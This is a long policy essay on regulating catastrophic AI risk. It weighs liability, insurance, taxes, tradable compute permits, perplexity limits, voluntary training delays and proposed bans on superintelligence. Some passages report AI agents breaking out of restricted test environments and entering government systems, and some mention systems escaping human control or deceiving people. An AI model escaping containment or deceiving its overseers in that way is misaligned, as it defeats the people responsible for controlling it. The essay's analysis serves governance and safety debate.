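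Nobody knows which real industries resemble the software sector in this example, and Pinter says setting separate rates would require precise calibration. The losses in the example are also survivable, since people keep half their income even when the shared loss occurs. A charge that makes such a loss slightly less likely is worth having, but for a catastrophe that could happen only once, a slight reduction might leave the risk far too high.

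### Punitive damages

Several proposals try to make liability work despite limited assets. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* says that under current American law, victims must prove the developer was negligent, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond the harm the victim suffered. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people have to pay for any injury they cause, even if they took reasonable precautions.

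Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove negligence, but a developer still couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Weil wrote in Noema that a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages in cases where the harm was small enough to compensate, so that developers pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens.

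Suppose the project from the start of this section also has a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident that would come from the same flaw and do $1 billion of damage. Ordinary damages for this accident add only $100 million to the firm's expected costs. To account for the $50 billion of expected harm from a catastrophe, a court would have to add $500 billion to the damages for the smaller accident. The firm can still lose only $200 billion, but its chance of losing it rises from one percent to about 10 percent. It now expects to pay about $20 billion, so it drops the project.

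So punitive damages can make up for a firm's limited assets, at least when smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes. They do less to deter a firm that underestimates the risk. If the firm thinks both kinds of accident are a tenth as likely as they are, it expects to pay about $2 billion and goes ahead. One verdict of this size would probably change its rivals' minds, but only after a smaller accident had happened.

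*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) raises four objections to this use of punitive damages. It would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that reliably indicate catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Juries would be guessing at how an accident relates to catastrophic risk, so awards would vary widely. Companies might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

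Companies might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil accepts this concern and replies that punitive damages should apply only where the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk. If a simple filter would have prevented the accident but left the underlying flaw in place, the extra damages would be low. This rule is sensible, but it requires a court to estimate how the accident relates to a catastrophe that has not happened.

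Other lawyers give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the central problem. But besides lawsuits, Weil's framework also requires developers to carry more insurance as their models gain potentially dangerous abilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk in February.

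### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can help when developers are too optimistic about the risk, because the insurer makes its own estimate and charges for it in advance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying the system that the United States uses for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for a very serious AI accident, or for an event that could easily have become one, even if the developer wasn't at fault. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure against it.

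Because the firms that most underestimate the danger tend to get ahead, Trout wants to require firms to pay an insurance premium now, rather than let them rely on their own guesses about a distant lawsuit.

Insurers might also act as regulators. Legal scholars point out that insurers often do this badly, because inspections are expensive and competitors can copy any safety advice they pay for. Trout replies that these problems would mostly disappear for catastrophic AI risks, which are so large that insurers would have to pool their money and would hardly compete. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers American nuclear plants for damage to outsiders and sends specialist engineers to inspect them. The plants' owners also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute once got a power company's chief executive removed by telling the company's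 board and the government regulator about warnings that managers had ignored.

The main objection is that the cap can keep premiums too low to deter harmful projects. In the running example, an insurer that puts the risk at one percent would charge about $2 billion, plus its costs, for $200 billion of cover. The firm would pay and go ahead with a project whose expected harm is $50 billion. Trout correctly answers that bankruptcy already caps what a firm can pay, so a cap set well above the firm's assets and backed by insurance improves on the present situation. But Trout also says that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would probably make developers do less rather than take more care, and that premiums without a cap would be prohibitive. Premiums should be prohibitive for a project that does more harm than good.

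Insurers may also be unwilling to sell this insurance. Guerreiro and colleagues cite reports that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

For risks that no private insurer can cover, Trout proposes that the government charge a fee for each large training run based on its estimated risk, which Trout acknowledges is in effect a Pigouvian tax. The fees nuclear plants used to pay for government cover depended only on maximum power output, so they gave operators no reason to run plants more safely. Trout would instead base the AI fee on a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

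The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the experts predicted, for example if 30 percent say that the risk is above one percent when the average prediction was 20 percent. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to answer honestly earns the most by doing the same. Developers would still have a reason to report low risks, so the government could leave out a developer's own answer when it calculates that developer's fee.

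A fee of $50 billion would stop the project in the example, whatever the firm believed and however little it owned. The method can get experts to report their honest estimates, but those estimates may still be wrong. If most of them believe the risk is 0.1 percent, the fee is $5 billion and the project goes ahead. Trout also points out that neither a government nor a company could pay for an existential catastrophe, so the fee would work against that risk only by preventing the training run. It buys no insurance that people could use afterwards.

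### Taxes on data, computing and use

Other proposals would tax something easier to measure than risk. When GPT-4 was new, Sammet and Wale suggested a tax proportional to the number of a model's parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the amount of training data, with an exemption for small models. They set the rate so that the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would be $1 billion, about 200 times what it cost to train. The tax would be $10 million for a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data, and almost nothing for a small program that detects skin cancer.

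Sammet and Wale considered a tax that rises more steeply with model size, but saw a danger that more efficient designs could sharply reduce what a dangerous model owes. Suppose such a model would owe $1 trillion, and then somebody finds a way to build one with half the parameters. Under their simpler formula, the tax would fall to $500 billion, which is still too much for anyone to pay, but under a steep enough formula it might fall by a factor of a million. Any tax on computing power has the same problem, because better methods let developers do more with less computing power.

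A reader of the proposal objected that AI isn't like carbon. A thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so it makes sense to charge each of them. But the first company to train a more powerful model creates most of the new danger, and a company that later trains a similar one adds much less. The reader suggested taxing models by how close they come to the most advanced one, but preferred to require permission from an international body, since perhaps fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of winning the race. Sammet and Wale said they had been having similar thoughts. The objection is convincing, because a tax loses much of its advantage over case-by-case decisions when there are only a few companies to watch.

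Taxing each use of a model is less suited to reducing catastrophic risk. By the time customers pay the tax, the developer has already trained the model. A fixed charge per query also favours larger models that can do more in one query, and these may be more dangerous.

*Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) proposes higher taxes on autonomous AI programs that score worse on an official index of harms, such as false statements and copyright infringement. Countries would collect the tax based on where users are, because companies can easily move programs and servers but not customers. To separate the program from the rest of the business, the law would make the parent company fully liable unless it put the program in a separate subsidiary. Avi-Yonah is confident that every company would do this to limit its liability, as asbestos companies did.

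This could work well for frequent, measurable harms, and governments could update the index more easily than they could rewrite a list of banned uses. For catastrophic risk, the separate company would make things worse. The firm in the running example could put its project in a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets, and its expected payment would fall from $2 billion to $10 million. The index wouldn't help either, because a program can have an excellent score until it causes a catastrophe.

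The taxes that American politicians have proposed mostly have aims other than deterring catastrophic AI risk. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Sanders that would take a one-time tax in company stock to start a public wealth fund, a plan from Senator Mark Kelly to have technology firms help pay for workers and infrastructure, and a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use. But taxes have a practical advantage in Congress, because a budget procedure lets the Senate pass them with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes out of 100.

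Even a tax that deters nobody could pay for supervision. Testing and approval require experts, and Faivre and Cen report that the 2026 budget gave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation up to $10 million. The $1 billion that Sammet and Wale wanted to charge for one model would fund the center at that level for 100 years. Fees on tobacco companies already help pay for federal tobacco regulation. But an office that depends on fees from large training runs would lose its income if it had to stop them.

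## Could tradable compute permits or agreed capability limits contain the risk?

A tax on dangerous AI projects works only if the government sets it high enough, which requires an estimate of the risk. A cap limits the activity directly, but the government needs a way to measure it. For AI, the usual measure is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

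### Permits weighted by risk

In February 2026 Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed a market in permits for training compute. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, partly by how much compute they use, and cap the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits to cover their runs. Independent evaluators would assess a developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse, and the regulator would use their findings to set a risk multiplier on the number of permits the developer needs.

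Suppose one permit covers 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer plans a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The developer needs 100 permits at a multiplier of 1, 150 if weak safeguards raise the multiplier to 1.5, and 80 if strong safeguards lower it to 0.8. If a permit costs $1 million, moving from weak to strong safeguards saves $70 million, so the developer has a reason to spend up to that much on the improvement.

The Montreal Protocol used weights too, but chemists could measure how much ozone each chemical destroyed. A multiplier for a model that doesn't exist yet would have to be based on the developer's earlier models and its plans, and every developer would stand to gain or lose millions of dollars depending on the number chosen. If every developer's multiplier fell to 0.5, the same permits would allow twice as much compute, which would be acceptable only if each unit of compute had really become half as dangerous.

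Christoph would enforce the cap with random audits and escalating penalties, so that complying costs less than cheating. If a firm could save $100 million by hiding a training run, and auditors would catch it one time in five, the penalty would have to be more than $500 million. A firm might not be able to pay that after an accident. A deposit, which *AI Cap-and-Trade* mentions as an option, could get around this. The developer would pay in advance and get the money back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. But neither a penalty nor a lost deposit undoes a training run that has already produced something dangerous.

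Auctioning permits would raise money, and Christoph would spend some of it on auditors and testing in countries that have neither. Christoph also acknowledges that compute isn't the same as harm, that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments might use the monitoring to spy on private research.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi propose a market with a different purpose, which is to cut emissions and let academics and small companies earn money from being efficient. It would limit the computation that companies use to run their models, whereas Christoph's would limit training. By Bornstein and Bedi's figures, answering 2.5 billion prompts a day takes about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, not far below the 10²⁷ that training a leading model was approaching. They expect some benefit for safety, because fewer people would have to trust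 a handful of giant firms, but they aren't trying to keep any particular system from existing.

A scheme like Bornstein and Bedi's rewards firms for getting more out of each calculation. That's good for electricity use but a problem for a cap meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach. Their own case study is DeepSeek. American export controls limited the chips that Chinese firms could buy, and DeepSeek responded with designs that matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. Christoph's cap would give every developer the same incentive to make models more efficient.

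### When one firm buys most of the permits

Carbon dioxide mixes in the air, so a tonne from a Polish power station warms the climate as much as a tonne from a Spanish one. Once a regulator has fixed total emissions, trading permits is safe because it doesn't matter who emits each tonne. AI risk may depend much more on the most capable single system than on total compute.

Suppose ten firms hold ten permits each, and any system trained with more than 50 permits' worth of compute might escape human control. At first, no firm has enough permits to train such a system. Then one firm buys 50 permits from the others and uses all 60 for one training run. The total is still 100 permits and every firm has obeyed the law, but this run exceeds the 50-permit danger threshold.

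Firms would have a reason to make trades like this. If customers mostly want the best model, one run of 60 units may be worth more than six runs of ten, and the firm planning it can outbid everyone else for permits. The problem is similar to that of the two lakes, where a trade kept total waste constant but ruined one lake.

The simplest fix is a ceiling on the compute used for each model, set safely below the danger line, that applies however many permits a firm holds. With a ceiling of 40 units, firms could trade freely as long as no model used more than 40. The ceiling has to cover all the compute that goes into a model, across firms and years. Otherwise a firm could train a model with 30 units in December and add another 30 in January, or two firms could pool their permits to exceed the ceiling.

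Christoph's multiplier could have the same effect if it rose with the size of the run. If there were only 100 permits, a multiplier of 2 for runs above 50 units would prevent them, because even a run of 51 units would need 102 permits. A multiplier of 1.5 wouldn't be enough, since a run of 60 units would need only 90.

The rule that prevents the catastrophe is a ban on training runs above a certain size. A permit market below that size still has some use, because it limits total compute and lets the most valuable runs go ahead. Limiting the total matters for risks that grow with the number of powerful models, such as misuse. But trading saves the most money when there are many firms with very different costs, and only a few firms train the largest models. If the main worry is the single most capable system, a government could set the size limit without creating a permit market.

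### What compute leaves out

Compute is attractive to regulators because it is physical. Cloud companies already meter it by the hour, and an inspector can in principle find a large cluster of chips before anyone has trained a dangerous model on it. Draft treaties to ban superintelligence also use compute limits. But compute is only an input, and the research group Epoch AI explains that developers with better software can reach the same capability with less compute.

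If software improvements halve the compute needed for any given ability each year, the danger line in the example falls from 50 units to 25 after one year and 12.5 after two. A ceiling of 40 is too high after about four months. To keep the same margin of safety, the regulator has to halve the ceiling every year and know that this is the right rate. The American sulphur market had trouble with a much easier adjustment because the EPA had no power to tighten the cap.

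One reason to expect the line to fall more slowly under a strict ceiling is that many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method saves almost nothing at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A firm that couldn't do large runs would lose much of the benefit of such methods, and might never notice that they work.

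OpenAI recently published pretraining data that are relevant to how fast all this can change. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the data track its performance using perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss.

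Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same hidden sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If the losses are measured in natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by 2 percent a year and is now falling by 14 percent a year.

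If better methods caused most of this, a compute limit that looked safe in 2025 could have been out of date by the middle of 2026. But the trend alone doesn't show how much came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on size. If so, a compute cap would have stopped part of the jump, and progress may not continue at that pace. A regulator who lowers the cap on a fixed schedule would still have difficulty, because two years of progress can arrive within a few months.

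What the jump means for models' capabilities is also somewhat uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad capability indices show no matching break. METR has suggested, as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

### Limits on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity be used to limit AI directly, by informing safety standards shared by all developers. Developers would commit not to exceed certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring what their models do.

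On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" that OpenAI has. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

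A perplexity limit would solve two of the problems with compute permits. It covers better methods as well as bigger training runs, because both lower perplexity. It also applies to each model separately, so nobody can buy the right to exceed it.

The main weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. This is how models learn to solve hard problems, write working programs and act as assistants. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures. But he warns that a limit based on loss would give companies a reason to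 get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

As Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, more reinforcement learning could make matters worse because it has alignment problems of its own. Lorica also gives an example of how much the measure can miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. If those are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Kaplan compares with loss, the gap is well over a year of progress at the usual pace.

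The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan here. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the published data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would barely have constrained OpenAI before 2026, even though its models improved enormously over that period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

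In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit would slow progress. The study covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released over 18 months, and measures the perplexity of the base model behind each one. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (35 to 75 percent, allowing for statistical error) didn't depend on better perplexity, and a limit could at most halve the rate of progress.

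Suppose a dangerous level of ability is 20 points away. Developers would reach it in about a year and a half at 13.3 points a year, or in almost three years at 6.9. The delay is useful if people spend it learning to control such systems, but the limit doesn't stop developers from reaching that level. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models. It may also be too optimistic, because companies under a limit would move their effort to whatever it didn't cover.

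Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives zero probability to any word containing the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once. Subtler tricks, such as training a model on a goal other than predicting the next word, would be harder to judge, and auditors would need to read the company's data and code.

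Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies under a limit would keep finding better training methods without using them, and that anyone who stole those methods or broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. They would like to restrict research on pretraining methods as well, but they still support the limit as OpenAI stated it, provided that a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply.

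### Limiting research

Another way to keep the stockpile small is to limit the research that produces it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. The company in their example devotes 64 percent to this, and they consider a cap of 15 percent. The company could use the rest to serve customers and study safety.

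Research needs computing power because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

Speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company cuts research compute from 64 to 15 percent of its total and changes nothing else, progress slows to about 52 percent of its former speed. Progress falls less than compute because the researchers, including AI ones, still have ideas and choose their experiments more carefully.

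Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this probably isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe, and that governments should use the year to agree on something more durable.

A cap on research also needs better records than an electricity meter or a cloud bill provides. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies could evade almost any such limit by doing forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Companies would therefore have to report what they use their computing power for, and outside auditors would check the reports. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra measures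 could reduce the error to about six percent. Christoph's permits have the same problem, because a bill shows how long the chips ran but not whether they were training a new model or answering customers.

### Voluntary delays

Companies can also slow down without an agreement. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable.

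The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much difference such measures would make. Its estimates for the delay and the waiting periods come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
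| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

A six-week delay in training sets Anthropic back only a few days because its other research continues. By the time training starts, the company will have better methods and can make up most of the lost time. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new generation of models. All these numbers are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

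Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because if Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would have given up half its lead while the world gained a few days. According to Constantin, OpenAI did something similar in September. When an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

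In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that restraint can still spread through what Anthropic calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies take more interest in the practice. This argument has some support, since Anthropic published its loss curve 12 days after OpenAI published its own, which Kaplan described as responding in kind. But publishing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, and a rival that sees Anthropic slow down can gain by not slowing down itself.

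Amodei wants the law to go further than Anthropic has on its own. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing by evaluators with the same access as employees, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days that a government agency could extend. He opposes a complete stop, calling it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Lifland would prefer to pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States couldn't slow down for years on its own without losing its lead. It may have more room to slow down than this suggests. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) points out that the United States has about nine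 times as much AI computing power as China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that American limits would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal.

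## What would a ban on superintelligence prohibit, and could it be enforced?

The limits discussed so far would slow AI development or keep it below a certain size. Lawmakers in Washington and London have proposed making it a crime to build a superintelligence at all. To enforce such a ban, a prosecutor would have to tell whether a particular system is a superintelligence, preferably before anyone has built it.

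### What the drafts would forbid

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published earlier that month, used a broader definition that included systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so.

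The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before a public release. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. The maximum prison sentence would be 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

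The bill, S. 5493, is still a proposal and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, the libertarian magazine Reason reported that Casar wanted a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, uses a different test. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, it covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can subvert or sideline the human authorities. So an AI that outperformed every living mathematician wouldn't count unless it could also defeat the authorities, though a less intelligent system might if it could seize control of the power grid. The bill would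 create criminal offences, restrict precursors to superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a global ban. It is a private member's bill, which rarely become law, and the government has already rejected the idea.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The treaty would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which avoids having to judge whether a system is superintelligent. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

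The treaty's limit on training compute is a tenth of the level at which the American pause begins. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would forbid anyone to train another model with that much compute, even though the model would fall below the American compute threshold.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Other countries with influence over AI could join. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can respond quickly. They would also let it change the compute limits after the treaty takes effect, a power the EPA lacked over sulphur. But with only two members, each could presumably block a change the other wanted.

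### A much narrower ban

The European Union already forbids some uses of AI. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 of its AI Act lists eight practices:

- manipulating people covertly into harmful decisions
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty
- scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
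- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person

These rules have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or seven percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

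Enforcing this list doesn't require anybody to decide how intelligent a system is. An inspector who finds a call centre using software to read its employees' moods has found a violation, although the same software might be legal in a hospital. But Article 5 bans uses, so it doesn't stop anybody from training a superintelligence. Elsewhere the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The American bill uses the same threshold, but under the Act the developer may continue, though it has to test the model and report serious incidents.

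| | US bill | UK bill | Draft treaty | EU Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Ability compared with people, or power to disempower them | Power to subvert the authorities | Training compute and type of research | Use in a particular setting |
| Can it stop training? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main sanctions | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution | Fines or prison | Sanctions, then measures to disrupt the work | Fines |
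| Status | Introduced | Introduced | Researchers' draft | In force |

### Would a ban cover today's AI?

Reason objects that the American bill would outlaw systems that companies already have. The bill would ban superintelligence and any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. The first characteristic is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving people, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modifying its own functions.

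The sponsors claim in their own press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can hack into computers, both of which are listed characteristics. Reason also cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. People could argue about whether doubling the speed counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties also cover recklessness, so a developer could go to prison without intending to build a forbidden system.

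Supporters can reply that the bill is meant to cover systems like these. If current models already show the warning signs, a law that applies only to superintelligence may come too late. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. This position is consistent, but it means the bill would ban products that many people use at work every day. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. It would spare narrow tools, such as a program that reads X-rays, but it's much less clear that it would spare the general assistants that most people mean by AI.

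So the objection is convincing against the list of precursors and weaker against the ban on superintelligence itself. Congress could rewrite the list using measured levels of capability, for example by banning systems that complete a stated share of AI research tasks without human help. But developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and by then they might have committed the crime.

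A compute limit solves this problem because a developer knows how large a training run will be before starting it. But compute is only a rough measure of capability, so the limit tracks danger less closely. The treaty exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars, which helps with harmless systems above the limit but not with dangerous ones below it.

American courts could also strike down a vaguely worded ban, because judges can overturn a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Losing in court could delay regulation for decades, as a court loss did with asbestos.

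### Permanent bans, conditional bans and approval before release

Suppose that in 2035 a developer has a design for a superintelligence and good evidence that it is safe. Under a permanent ban, the developer would have to persuade the legislature to repeal the law. Under a ban that ends once stated conditions are met, it would have to show that they have been met. Under a rule that requires approval before release, it could build the system, submit the evidence and wait for a regulator to decide on that one product.

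The American bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced systems until the department is ready, and from then on require the department's approval for each release. "Permanently" here means that the ban would continue unless a later Congress ended it.

The American pause would end once the department had hired people and written rules, which has little to do with the danger. The department might do both within a year or two, before anyone has learned how to control a more capable AI. But a president who disliked the department could leave it half empty, and the pause would continue indefinitely even if the safety problems had been solved.

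Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that are closer to the actual problem. Lifting the treaty's restrictions might require a years-long record of researchers solving problems in AI alignment, a consensus that their methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. These conditions are sensible but hard to confirm. Researchers can test their methods only on weaker systems, and two governments could disagree for years about whether the results apply to superintelligence.

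Such a halt could last for decades. One objection is that a short pause would be enough because AI could do most of the alignment research, which is a major aim of Anthropic's alignment team. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. But the first systems able to help may not be good enough, or may not be trustworthy themselves. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is. That uncertainty is a good reason to avoid a fixed end date, but it doesn't justify a ban with no conditions for lifting it, since researchers might solve the problem sooner than expected.

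Approval before release is the least restrictive of these rules and takes effect the latest. By the time the regulator sees the system, the company has trained it and may be using it internally. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed gaps in British regulation that include pre-release safety evidence, but also controls on training and internal deployment, containment, and a power to stop. It noted that AI agents had already broken out of test environments and entered government systems.

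Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly approve one in every 100 dangerous systems, and companies submit 20 of them over the years, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one gets through. That might be a reasonable standard for medicines, since a regulator can withdraw a bad drug after some people have been hurt.

Enforcement also depends on the size of the penalty. Another Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI. Congress Docket, an unofficial site that summarises bills, gives the fine for violations as at least $1 million a day. A company that expected to make $10 billion from a release could pay that minimum for 27 years before losing money. Unless the government charged much more than the minimum, the fine would work like a fairly small tax.

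### What the US government did in June 2026

The United States has already taken powerful models off the market without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

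An executive order that month had described a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in October the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

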